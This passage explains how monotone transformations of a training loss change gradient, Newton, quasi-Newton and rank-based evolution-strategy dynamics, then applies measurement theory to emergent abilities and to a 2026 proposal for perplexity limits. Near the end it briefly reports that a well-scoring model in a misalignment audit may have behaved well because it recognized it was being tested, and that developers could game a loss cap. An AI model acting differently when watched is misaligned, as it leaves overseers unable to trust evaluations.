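Choi and Wang apply the same idea to Langevin dynamics, where it amounts to dividing the gradient by 1 + (L − c)/T when the loss L is above the threshold c, apart from smoothing near c. The standard bound on the convergence time for the original loss grows exponentially with the barrier height divided by the temperature T, but they prove a bound for the transformed loss that grows only polynomially. However, c has to lie between the global minimum and the bottom of the trap that is hardest to escape, and someone searching for the global minimum usually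 doesn't know either value.

### Noise from minibatches

Stochastic gradient descent has no separate temperature setting. Its noise comes from the minibatch gradients, so transforming the loss transforms the noise as well, and doubling the loss is still equivalent to doubling the learning rate.

Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025), in *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes*, show what this does to escape times. If the gradient noise is Gaussian with the same variance σ² in every direction and at every point, the number of steps needed to climb a barrier of height ΔL is roughly

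exp(2ΔL / (ησ²))

The quantity ησ²/2 therefore acts as the temperature. Doubling the loss doubles ΔL but quadruples σ², so it halves the exponent and makes escape easier. In Langevin dynamics, where the noise stays the same, doubling the loss doubles the exponent and makes escape harder.

Azizian and colleagues checked the formula on a function of two parameters with three minima, using 500 runs at each learning rate η. The average time to reach the global minimum grew with 1/η almost exactly as predicted. Some runs first fell into a deeper trap on the other side, and the barrier out of that trap mattered rather than the one on the direct route, because escaping the trap accounted for most of the average time.

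For a general f, suppose training multiplies every minibatch gradient by f′(L), where L is the loss on the full data set. (Applying f to each minibatch's mean loss would also change the average update.) The temperature on the original loss is then T · f′(L) instead of T/f′(L), and the exponent for an escape is the integral of dL/(T f′(L)) from the minimum to the saddle. The next table repeats the earlier example for this kind of noise, assuming T is 0.25 everywhere under the original loss.

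| Loss used | Barrier of height 1 | Barrier of height 2 |
|---|---|---|
| L | 55 | 2,981 |
| 2L | 7.4 | 55 |
| log(1 + L) | 403 | 8.9 million |
| e^L | 13 | 32 |

The logarithm now makes both escapes harder and the exponential makes them easier, the reverse of what happens with noise of fixed strength. So whether a transformation raises or lowers a barrier depends on where the noise comes from.

### Noise that grows with the loss

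In practice, the strength of minibatch noise varies across parameter space. With squared error, the gradient for each example is the prediction error multiplied by the gradient of the prediction, so large errors produce large fluctuations. In *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021) derive that near a minimum the variance of the noise is approximately proportional to the loss L. They then switch to a clock that runs at rate L, on which training follows the gradient of log L with noise whose strength no longer depends on the loss.

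The escape time therefore depends on the ratio of the loss at the saddle to the loss at the minimum, raised to a power, rather than on their difference. If the curvatures are the same, climbing from a loss of 0.1 to 0.2 is as hard as climbing from 1 to 2. The noise vanishes at a minimum with zero loss, so the parameters could never leave either minimum in the worked example. Multiplying the loss by a constant a still matters only through the learning rate, because log(aL) differs from log L by a constant.

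Mori and colleagues measured the noise in two image classifiers and found it roughly proportional to the loss late in training, but not early on. They also trained a small network to tell odd digits from even ones, and measured how long the noise took to raise the loss from its settled value to various multiples of that value. The times followed a power law with the predicted exponent. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they chose one quantity in the exponent, the number of strongly curved directions, to fit the data. The network also had no known barrier to cross, so they measured the time to reach a chosen loss threshold instead.

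Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024) derive the same logarithm in *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* They prove that the long-run distribution over critical points resembles a Gibbs distribution whose temperature is the learning rate, but with the loss L in the exponent replaced by an "energy" that also depends on the noise. If the variance is constant, the energy is proportional to L. If the variance is proportional to L + k for a positive constant k, the energy is proportional to log(L + k). Both results assume that the noise is equally strong in all directions. If its strength varies with direction, the point with the lowest energy may not be the global minimum of the loss.

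### How well a single temperature describes training

The Arrhenius law can fit stochastic gradient descent closely even when its barrier height is wrong. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, studied a three-layer linear network with 170 parameters. A penalty on large weights created a trap in which the network had learned only one of two features. If the temperature is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, the logarithm of the escape time should be linear in the inverse learning rate. A linear fit gave an R² of 0.991 over a tenfold range of learning rates.

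But the slope implied a barrier of about 0.15, while the lowest route out of the trap rises by only 0.003. Ersoy and Wiesner attribute the difference to the many other directions in which the parameters can move. Their fit supports the effect of the learning rate, and hence of a constant factor in the loss, but it does not show that one can predict escape times from the height of the loss. They also kept the batch size fixed, so they did not test how escape times depend on it.

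*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) argues that no ordinary training setting supplies a true temperature, because minibatch noise is much stronger in some directions than in others and shrinks where the gradients shrink. In its experiments, the power of this noise differed by a factor of 2.5 between two states of the same network. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics of an Ideal Gas?* (2025) cites a result by Chaudhari and Soatto that the long-run distribution has the training loss in its exponent only if the noise is equally strong in all directions.

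Unequal noise can also keep the parameters circulating after the loss has levelled off. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes these persistent currents as a basic departure from thermal equilibrium. Langevin dynamics at a fixed temperature has no such currents in its long-run state for any increasing function of the loss, so transforming the loss cannot reproduce them.

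## Training methods built to ignore increasing transformations

Gradient descent with a fixed learning rate takes different steps on L and f(L) because the length of the gradient depends on f. Newton's method only partly avoids this dependence, but methods that use the loss only to rank parameter settings visit the same points for every strictly increasing f, however large their steps.

### Newton's method

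Newton's method uses second derivatives to choose the direction and length of each step. Let g be the gradient of L and H its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The method approximates L by a quadratic with the same gradient and Hessian at the current parameters, and jumps to the point where the gradient of that quadratic is zero:

new θ = θ − H⁻¹g

Multiplying the loss by a constant multiplies both g and H, so the factor cancels. For a general f, differentiating ∇f(L) = f′(L)g again gives

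Hessian of f(L) = f′(L)H + f″(L)ggᵀ

where ggᵀ is the matrix with entry gᵢgⱼ in row i and column j. To find the new step, write p = H⁻¹g and q = gᵀp. Since Hp = g, applying the new Hessian to p gives

(f′H + f″ggᵀ)p = (f′ + f″q)g

The gradient of f(L) is f′g, so Newton's method on f(L) subtracts

p · f′ / (f′ + f″q)

If both Hessians are invertible, this is the step on L multiplied by a single number, so it stays on the same line, but its length can change and its direction can reverse.

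For the earlier loss ½(x² + 4y²), p = (x, y) and q = 2L. The table shows one Newton step from (1, 1).

| Loss used | Multiplier | Position after one step |
|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | (0, 0) |
| 2L | 1 | (0, 0) |
| L² | 1/3 | (0.67, 0.67) |
| e^L | 1/6 | (0.83, 0.83) |
| √L | Undefined | No step |
| log L | −1 | (2, 2) |

Newton's method loses its usual speed near the minimum of L² because each step covers only a third of the remaining distance. On e^L, it regains that speed as the loss falls, because the multiplier approaches 1. The graph of √L is a cone with no curvature along the line to the minimum, so the Hessian of √L has no inverse. On log L, each Newton step doubles the distance from the minimum.

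An exact line search removes these differences wherever the Newton line exists. It moves to the lowest point on the line, which is the same for L and f(L). The search must cover both directions because the multiplier can be negative. Gradient descent with an exact line search also visits the same points for L and f(L).

### Quasi-Newton methods and nonlinear scaling

The Hessian of a model with n parameters has n² entries, which is too many to compute for a large model. Quasi-Newton methods, also called variable-metric methods, instead estimate the inverse Hessian from the gradients they meet during the run. Moghrabi (2002), in *Scaling Methods for Quasi-Newton Methods*, gives the usual requirement. If the last step moved the parameters by s and changed the gradient by y, the new estimate B should satisfy the secant equation

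By = s

On a quadratic loss, the true inverse Hessian satisfies this equation exactly.

Even multiplying the loss by a constant can affect these methods, because they usually start with the identity matrix as their estimate, whatever the scale of the loss. Shanno and Phua showed that rescaling this matrix once, after the first step, removes the effect from later updates. Oren's self-scaling methods rescale the estimate at every step, and *Self-Scaling Variable Metric (SSVM) Algorithms* describes a subclass of them that is unaffected by scaling the objective or the variables.

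A general f causes a further problem because it scales the two gradients in y by different factors. Suppose a step on L = ½(x₁² + 4x₂²) goes from (1, 1) to (0.6, −0.6). The gradient of L changes by (−0.4, −6.4), while the gradient of L² changes by (−3.92, −24.32). The second component is 16 times the first for L but only about 6.2 times the first for L², so neither change is a constant multiple of the other.

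Knowing f′ would solve the problem. For L², f′ falls from 5 to 1.8 during this step, so multiplying the later gradient by 5/1.8 before subtracting the earlier one gives (−2, −32), exactly five times the change in the gradient of L. Rescaling the estimate then removes the factor of 5.

If f is unknown, a method has to either estimate this ratio from the losses and gradients it observes or use an update rule that does not need it. In *A variable-metric method for function minimization derived from invariancy to nonlinear scaling*, Spedicato (1976) derived a quasi-Newton method from invariance to nonlinear scaling, which here means replacing L with f(L).

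A single correction may not be enough. On one of Moghrabi's test problems, a power of a quadratic function proposed by Oren and Spedicato, the standard BFGS method with 30 parameters needed 374 function evaluations to reach the required accuracy. Rescaling once at the start raised this to 747, while Oren's method, which rescales at every step, needed only 85. This fits the derivation above, since f′ keeps changing as the loss falls.

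Other researchers pursued the same invariance in conjugate gradient methods, which combine the current gradient with the previous search direction. Moghrabi (2004), in *A Logarithmic Conjugate Gradient Method Invariant to Nonlinear Scaling*, proposes a method whose invariance is guaranteed only when L is a strictly convex quadratic. Li and Deng (1996) proved convergence theorems for two earlier extended methods, whose convergence had been an open problem even with exact line searches.

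### An evolution strategy with four candidates

Evolution strategies do not need derivatives. They keep a probability distribution over parameter settings, often a Gaussian, and move it towards settings with a low loss. Akimoto and Ollivier (2013), in *Objective Improvement in Information-Geometric Optimization*, describe a ranking-based version. Each round has four steps:

1. Sample several candidate settings from the distribution.
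2. Compute the loss of each candidate and sort the candidates.
3. Give each candidate a weight that depends only on its rank.
4. Move the distribution towards the candidates with the largest weights.

For the mean m of a Gaussian, the last step is

new m = m + η · (w₁(θ₁ − m) + … + w_N(θ_N − m))

Suppose the mean is (1, 1), the step size η is 1, and the best two of four candidates each get a weight of ½.

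| Candidate | L | L³ | Rank | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.125 | 1 | ½ |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 8 | 2 | ½ |
| (2, 1) | 4 | 64 | 3 | 0 |
| (1, 2) | 8.5 | 614 | 4 | 0 |

The new mean is (0.5, 0.5) for both L and L³ because the ranks are the same. If both runs use the same random numbers, they also draw the same candidates in every later round. *Linear Convergence of Comparison-based Step-size Adaptive Randomized Search* (2013) proves the same result for a class of ranking-based methods that also adapt their step size, so L and f(L) give identical sequences of points and step sizes.

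The function f does not have to be smooth or even continuous. Applying the earlier function (u − 1)³, which stalled gradient flow, has no effect on a ranking-based strategy.

Rankings can also differ between losses that have the same gradient flow paths. The earlier two-basin losses L and M are an example, so a strategy that samples from both basins can behave differently on L and M.

### Raw, standardized and ranked losses

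Not every evolution strategy uses ranks. A common alternative weights each displacement θᵢ − m by the candidate's loss and moves m in the direction opposite to the weighted sum. On average, this follows the negative gradient of a random candidate's expected loss. Replacing L with f(L) puts f inside an expectation, as with expected utility, so a general f can change the direction of the step.

In the four-candidate example, the loss-weighted displacements add up to (2, 8) for L and (56, 614) for L³. The mean therefore moves about 4 times as far in y as in x under L, but about 11 times as far under L³. With ranking, it moves equally far in x and y under either loss.

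| What determines the weights | y movement relative to x, under L | Under L³ | Changes to the loss that preserve the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw losses | 4 | 11 | Adding a constant, exactly or on average |
| Standardized losses | 4 | 11 | Positive affine transformations |
| Ranks | 1 | 1 | Strictly increasing transformations |

Standardizing losses across candidates works like standardizing rewards across answers in GRPO. With raw losses, adding a constant has no effect if the candidates come in mirror-image pairs around the mean, as they do here. Otherwise its effect is zero only on average. Multiplying raw losses by a constant changes the length of the step, as in gradient descent. *Accelerating Evolutionary Strategy via Rao-Blackwellizing Realization of Uncertain Input* (2026) notes that this sensitivity can worsen performance, and transforms the objective before estimating the gradient.

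Strategies that estimate curvature from loss values need more than the ranks of those values. *Convergence Analysis of the Hessian Estimation Evolution Strategy* (2020) compares one such strategy with CMA-ES, which adapts both the mean and the shape of its Gaussian. CMA-ES is invariant under every strictly increasing transformation of the loss, while the Hessian-estimating strategy is invariant only under positive affine ones.

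The same distinction matters when fine-tuning a language model with an evolution strategy. Each candidate is a copy of the model with slightly different parameters, and its score can be its average reward over a set of prompts. Suppose four copies answer 10%, 20%, 40% and 80% of the questions correctly. Standardizing these scores gives the third copy a weight of 0.09, while standardizing their logarithms gives it 0.45. A rank-based weight would be the same in both cases.

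Standardizing removes the effect of f for GRPO's right-or-wrong rewards, but it can't do so here because an average over many prompts can take more than two values. Evolution strategies can therefore differ in which rewards they treat as equivalent, depending on how their code turns rewards into weights.

Ranking removes the effect of f even when each copy's score is an average over a small batch of prompts, as long as f acts on that average. Applying f to each prompt's reward before averaging can change the ranks.

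### Information-Geometric Optimization

*Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (Ollivier, Arnold and colleagues, 2011) identifies the objective that ranking-based strategies follow when the number of candidates is large. This objective differs from the expected loss because the paper's framework, IGO, replaces the loss of a setting with its quantile under the current sampling distribution.

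Let P be the current distribution and φ its parameters, such as the mean and covariance of a Gaussian. Ignoring ties, the quantile of a setting θ is

q(θ) = the probability that a new draw from P has a lower loss than θ

The quantile q(θ) is the fraction of draws θ′ with a lower loss than θ. A fixed, non-increasing function w turns this quantile into a weight W(θ) = w(q(θ)). For instance, w can be 1 for the best quarter of the distribution and 0 for the rest. Replacing L with f(L), where f is strictly increasing, changes neither q nor W, because f(L(θ′)) is below f(L(θ)) exactly when L(θ′) is below L(θ).

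IGO then changes φ to increase the average weight

J(φ) = average of W(θ) over draws θ from the distribution with parameters φ

During each infinitesimal step, W stays fixed at the values computed from the current distribution. Recomputing the quantiles as φ changes would make J useless, because a quarter of the draws from any distribution without ties are in the best quarter. The average weight would always be ¼, and its gradient zero.

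The direction of the change is the natural gradient. If p is the density of the distribution, the Fisher information matrix F is the average of (∇log p)(∇log p)ᵀ, where the gradients are with respect to φ. The IGO flow is

dφ/dt = F⁻¹∇J(φ)

This direction gives the largest increase in J for a given small change in the distribution, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Unlike the ordinary gradient, which measures change in the parameters, the natural gradient produces a flow that does not depend on how the distribution is parameterized, for example whether a Gaussian is described by its standard deviation or its variance.

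For the mean of a one-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the derivative of log p is (θ − m)/σ² and the Fisher information is 1/σ². Dividing the derivative by the Fisher information leaves θ − m. The update in the four-candidate example estimates the average of these displacements, weighted by W, from a finite sample.

Ollivier and colleagues prove that this finite-sample update converges to the exact one as the number of candidates grows. Some earlier work had derived evolution strategies from the expected loss and added ranks afterwards to improve stability. The convergence result shows that these strategies actually increase the weighted quantile. The proof doesn't establish how many candidates are enough, but Ollivier and colleagues suspect it is more than people normally use.

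### From one function to a class

Ollivier and colleagues treat invariance as a way to generalize from one test problem to many. If an invariant method works well on L, it works equally well on L³ and the cube root of L, because it visits the same points. The guarantee can extend from a convex loss to a non-convex or non-smooth one. Convergence rates also carry over, unlike those of gradient flow, if one measures distance from the minimum against the number of steps.

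Toure, Gissler and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling-invariant Functions versus Positively Homogeneous Functions*, study a large family to which this argument applies. A function belongs to it if multiplying the distances of any two points from a fixed reference point by the same factor never changes which has the lower value. They prove that every continuous function in this family is a strictly monotonic transformation of some function p with

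p(ρx) = ρp(x) for every positive ρ

taking the reference point as zero. A length is one example of p. For ranking-based methods, *Global linear convergence of Evolution Strategies with recombination on scaling-invariant functions* (2021) studies convergence on this family, where only the ranking of candidates affects the updates.

IGO also gives a guarantee that does not depend on the scale of the loss. If w gives equal weight to the best fraction of candidates and none to the rest, the corresponding quantile of the loss (the median, if the fraction is half) never gets worse along the flow. Akimoto and Ollivier extend this to finite steps for exponential families of distributions, which include Gaussians. With an unlimited number of candidates and a suitable parameterization, the quantile does not get worse at any step size up to 1, whatever the loss. In contrast, doubling the loss can make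 gradient descent diverge if the step size stays the same.

Poor performance also carries over to increasing transformations of the objective, so invariance alone does not make a method effective. Invariance under these transformations also does not imply invariance under changes of coordinates. *Experimental Comparisons of Derivative Free Optimization Algorithms* (2010) gives particle swarm optimization as an example. It is comparison-based but usually depends on the choice of axes because it updates each coordinate separately. IGO with Gaussians of any shape is also invariant under affine changes of coordinates, apart from the choice of starting distribution.

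### What ranks leave out

Ranks discard the sizes of improvements. In the four-candidate example, lowering the best loss from 0.5 to a millionth would not change the update, and neither would raising the worst loss from 8.5 to a million. This protects training from extreme values but loses information that could be useful. Four candidates without ties have only 24 possible orders, while a gradient contains a separate number for every parameter. Standard software can compute a neural network's whole gradient with about as much computation as a few evaluations of the loss, so a method that gives up gradients gets much less information for the same computation.

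Noise can also make the ranking favour the candidate with the higher average loss. Suppose candidate A always has a measured loss of 1, while candidate B has a measured loss of 0 on 90% of evaluations and 20 on the other 10%, so its average loss is 2. With one evaluation each, B ranks ahead of A 90% of the time. Averaging ten evaluations of each candidate before ranking reduces this to 35%.

*LM-CMA* (2015) states that using ranks makes a method robust to noise only if the noise does not affect the comparisons that matter. An increasing transformation applied just before ranking is harmless even in the example of A and B.

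### Combining gradients with comparisons

A method can use gradients and still be invariant if it uses only their directions and f has a positive derivative. Normalized gradient descent uses only directions, but its steps never get shorter. A method can compare losses to adjust its step length without losing the invariance.

For example, a method can double the step length after a step that reduces the loss, and otherwise reject the step and halve the length. On the loss L = ½(x² + 4y²), a first step of length 1 from (1, 1) reduces the loss from 2.5 to 0.29. A step of length 2 would then raise it to 0.90, so the method rejects that step and tries a length of 1, which reduces the loss to 0.06. Replacing L with L³ doesn't change the step directions or the outcomes of the comparisons, so the method visits the same points.

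*A First-Order Variable Metric Method Invariant to Strictly Increasing Function Value Transformations* (Arnold and Fu, 2024) presents a method that combines gradients with several elements of evolution strategies. The method is exactly invariant to strictly increasing transformations of function values, unlike the usual quasi-Newton update, which depends on differences between gradients of different lengths. Arnold and Fu evaluated it against a quasi-Newton algorithm on a large set of test problems.

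## What is invariant in a training objective

People often describe a training run with claims such as "the loss halved" or "progress slowed". An increasing transformation of the loss changes the numbers behind these claims but not the path of gradient flow, so some of the claims may describe the formula chosen for the loss more than the training. Measurement theory, the study of how numbers represent things, has a test for identifying such claims.

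### The meaningfulness test

In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens classified scales by the transformations that preserve their information. An ordinal scale, such as finishing order in a race, allows any increasing transformation. An interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, allows only positive affine transformations, and a ratio scale, such as length, allows only multiplication by a positive constant. In *Basic Measurement Theory* (1963), Suppes and Zinnes organized the subject around two problems. The first is to show that numbers can represent something, and the second is to establish which other numbers would represent it equally well.

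A statement is meaningful if its truth or falsity stays the same under every permitted transformation of its scales (Marcus-Roberts and Roberts 1987, reproduced on the reference site Open Measure). "Today is twice as warm as yesterday" is not meaningful, because 20 °C is twice 10 °C but the same temperatures are 68 °F and 50 °F. "Today is warmer" is meaningful, and so is "today is colder", even though it is false on both scales.

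Suppes gives a less obvious case in *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic*. Suppose a test score is only ordinal, and someone claims that a lower ratio of score to age always goes with a lower IQ. A seven-year-old scores 3 and a twelve-year-old scores 7, so their ratios are 0.43 and 0.58. If the younger child has the higher IQ, the pair refutes the claim. But an increasing transformation can turn the 3 into a 6 and leave the 7 unchanged, which raises the younger child's ratio to 0.86, and the pair no longer refutes the claim.

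A statement that fails the test can still be meaningful. Dzhafarov points out in *Empirical Meaningfulness, Measurement-Dependent Constants, and Dimensional Analysis* that one can make any unambiguous statement pass by spelling out the constants that depend on the choice of scale. "Twice as warm" becomes "twice as far above the freezing point of water", which is true or false in any units. Similarly, "the loss halved" becomes "the average negative log-probability per word halved". The test is therefore most useful for finding claims that depend on a formula without naming it.

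The result also depends on which transformations one permits. Luce, in *Dimensionally Invariant Numerical Laws Correspond to Meaningful Qualitative Relations*, equates meaningful statements with relations that hold under every automorphism, a one-to-one mapping of a structure onto itself that preserves its relations. Roberts, in *On Luce's Theory of Meaningfulness*, argues that one must also consider endomorphisms, which preserve the relations but need not cover the whole structure. A similar choice arises for losses. If L can take any value from zero up, so can L + L², but 1 − e^(−L) always stays below 1. The claim that the loss can grow without limit is therefore invariant only if transformations like 1 − e^(−L) are excluded.

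### Claims about a training run

Here the permitted transformations are all smooth functions of the whole loss with a positive derivative, even if their range differs from that of L.

| Claim | Survives? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Setting A has a lower loss than setting B | Yes | f preserves order |
| The gradient is zero at A | Yes | f′(L) is never zero |
| Every route between two minima climbs above both | Yes | f preserves which points are higher |
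| The path reaches A before B | Yes | Only the clock changes |
| At a minimum, one direction curves ten times as much as another | Yes | f′(L) multiplies both curvatures |
| The loss halved | No | If cross-entropy falls from 2 to 1, perplexity falls by 63% |
| Progress slowed | No | The spacing of loss values changes |
| One barrier is twice as high as another | No | From a loss of 0, heights of 1 and 2 become 1.72 and 6.39 under e^L |

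The claim that "progress slowed" can change under an increasing transformation of the loss. If the loss L is 4, 2 and 1 at equally spaced times, it drops by 2 and then by 1, so progress seems to have slowed. The logarithm of L drops by 0.69 both times, so on that scale progress is steady. The function −1/L, which also increases with L, drops by 0.25 and then by 0.5, so on that scale progress has accelerated.

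Replacing L with f(L) preserves the ratio of two rates if both are measured at the same value of the loss. For example, if the loss is falling by 0.3 a day in one run and 0.1 a day in another when each reaches L = 2, the transformation multiplies both rates by f′(2), so the first run is still three times as fast. This assumes that f is applied to the records of finished runs, because training again on f(L) would also reparameterize time.

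The claim about curvature holds only at critical points, where the gradient is zero, because the Hessian of f(L) has an extra term everywhere else. Minima therefore stay minima, and saddles stay saddles with the same number of downhill directions.

### Comparing the sharpness of two minima

Applying f to the loss multiplies the sharpness at a minimum by f′(L). This factor cancels from a comparison of two minima only if they have the same loss. Suppose minimum A has a loss of 1 and a sharpness of 10, while minimum B has a loss of 2 and a sharpness of 6. Under e^L, the sharpness becomes 27 at A and 44 at B, so B is now sharper. If both losses were 1, A would be sharper under every permitted f.

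This matters for the idea, which goes back to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's *Flat Minima* (1997), that models at flatter minima perform better on new data. Among networks that fit their training data perfectly, with a loss of zero, the choice of f doesn't affect which minimum is flatter. Language models never predict text perfectly, and two of them rarely have the same loss, so the choice of f can affect the comparison.

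Even at equal losses, sharpness depends on the coordinates. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* (2017), Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues used this to argue that flatness, as usually defined, can't explain good performance. A simple example is a model that multiplies two parameters, with the loss (uv − 1)². The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same product and a loss of zero, but the sharpness is 4 at the first and about 200 at the second. So a claim that holds under every increasing function of the loss can still fail under a change of parameters.

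### Do abilities emerge suddenly?

A well-known dispute about language models concerned the same kind of rescaling. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On tasks such as arithmetic, accuracy stayed near zero as models grew and then rose steeply.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the steepness often comes from the metric. Models write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an exact-match metric gives credit only if every token is right. If a model gets each token of a ten-token answer right with independent probability p, the chance that the whole answer is right is p¹⁰.

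| Accuracy per token | Accuracy on the whole answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |

Equal gains in the left-hand column correspond to almost no gain in the right-hand column at first, and then to large gains. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by how many tokens were wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the apparent cases of emergence occurred under two metrics, one of them exact match. Schaeffer and colleagues also made image models show "emergent" abilities by choosing suitable metrics.

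Both columns rank the models in the same order. The claim that "the ability appeared suddenly" is about the spacing between scores, so it is not invariant. A truly flat stretch is invariant, because models with exactly the same accuracy stay level under every increasing function. But a small test can make a slow rise look flat. A model with 0.1% accuracy has about an 82% chance of getting no answers right on a test of 200 questions.

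Averaging over questions weakens the argument, because exact match raises each question's per-token accuracy to the tenth power before averaging. Suppose model A gets 70% of tokens right on each of two questions, while model B gets 100% on one and 20% on the other. A has the higher average per-token accuracy (70% against 60%), but B has the higher average exact match (50% against 2.8%). No increasing function relates the two averages, so switching between them can change which model scores higher, as well as how sudden the improvement looks.

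Jason Wei argued in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023) that in arithmetic only a fully correct answer is useful. This is a good reason to care about exact match, and "exact-match accuracy surged" is a meaningful claim because it includes the metric. But a surge in exact-match accuracy doesn't show that the underlying ability surged, since nobody has an independent scale for the ability.

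In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues plotted performance against pretraining loss, the loss on predicting text before any further training, instead of model size. On some tasks, models stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain value and then improved, even under continuous metrics. Such a threshold remains if the loss is expressed as perplexity instead of cross-entropy. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that accuracy on multiple-choice tests also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, which text loss alone doesn't determine. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 succeeds if the wrong ones have 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but fails if one of them has 0.5.

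### A limit on perplexity

In November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models and proposed common limits on loss, making loss thresholds a policy question. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specified milestone. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). OpenAI's best released model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was at 0.761 and an unreleased one at 0.732, according to the Chinese trade report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026).

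KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) notes that although the proposal refers to perplexity, OpenAI in practice measures its logarithm, the cross-entropy. This makes no difference to a single limit. With natural logarithms, a cross-entropy of 0.70 is a perplexity of 2.01, so a rule against going below either number stops the same models.

A series of loss limits is hard to space evenly because the spacing depends on the scale. Limits at 0.75, 0.70 and 0.65 are equally far apart in cross-entropy, but in perplexity the second step is about 5% smaller than the first. Other scales give larger differences. Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can get its loss below some unknown floor. If the floor is 0.60, the first step removes a third of the avoidable loss and the second removes half of what is left. If it is 0.30, the steps remove 11% and 12.5%. Equal steps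 in cross-entropy are therefore no reason to expect equal steps in capability or risk.

Whether progress has sped up can also depend on the scale used for the loss. The two lines that Cotra and Denain fitted to OpenAI's losses meet in February 2026. At that point both lines have the same loss, so the second rate of decline is 7.1 times the first under every smooth f, although averages over longer periods depend on the scale. But thirteen models are too few to tell whether the curve has a sharp corner or only bends. If it bends, one could replace each loss with minus the date on which the curve reached it, and progress would be steady by construction.

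Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. If so, it is hard to decide where to set a limit, even though the limit itself can be stated unambiguously.

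### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but gives three reasons not to rely on it as a limit. The most serious is that pretraining loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. The table uses figures that 机器之心 took from his article. The index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

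| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Applying an increasing function to the loss cannot remove this objection, because it would leave the models' ranking unchanged. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

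Progress also accelerated at different times on the two measures. The blogger nostalgebraist points out that on the capability index, OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and Anthropic's did in late 2025. But OpenAI's loss curve turned down in early 2026. Rescaling one measure can't reconcile these dates, because the two measures rank some models differently.

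Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among reasoning models with downloadable weights, the capability index at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as the frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Whether two models have the same perplexity doesn't depend on the formula for the loss, but the estimate that progress would at most halve depends on how the capability index is spaced.

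That spacing can be fragile even when the ranking is stable. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used benchmark scores to build a quality-adjusted price index for AI services and found that prices fell by 0.73 log points a year. Leaving out benchmarks that models may have seen in training hardly changed the ranking of models (agreement of 0.998), but it changed the estimated rate of price decline by 0.49 log points a year.

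Kaplan's next objection is that developers could make the loss look worse while giving up almost nothing, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme case in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A capable model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because one token with zero probability makes the average logarithm infinite. Transforming the average doesn't help, since the model would still rank last. Larsen and colleagues suggest that competent auditors would catch such tricks, and on balance they support the proposal.

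Kaplan also fears that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. The evidence, reported by 机器之心, is his audit of four Claude models, which gave misalignment scores of 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67 (lower is better) from the weakest pretrained model to the strongest. The argument depends only on the order of these scores, but four models is a small sample and Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. The best-scoring model also had the highest evaluation awareness, so it may have behaved well because it could tell it was being tested.

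### One scale for each developer

Everything so far assumes that all the models share one scale. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) says that OpenAI and Anthropic each use their own data and units, so one can compare only the shapes of their curves. Comparing shapes is safe only if a positive affine transformation relates the two scales, because other increasing transformations can change a curve's shape. Losses on two different data sets may not even be functions of each other.

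Tokenization also distorts comparisons between models, because developers usually average the loss per token and their tokenizers split text differently. Suppose two models each give a passage a total loss of 200, but one tokenizer splits it into 200 tokens and the other into 250. The losses per token are then 1.00 and 0.80, so a limit of 0.90 would stop only the second model, although both predict the passage equally well. Davidmanheim expects this to make Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit, since Anthropic uses more tokens per word.

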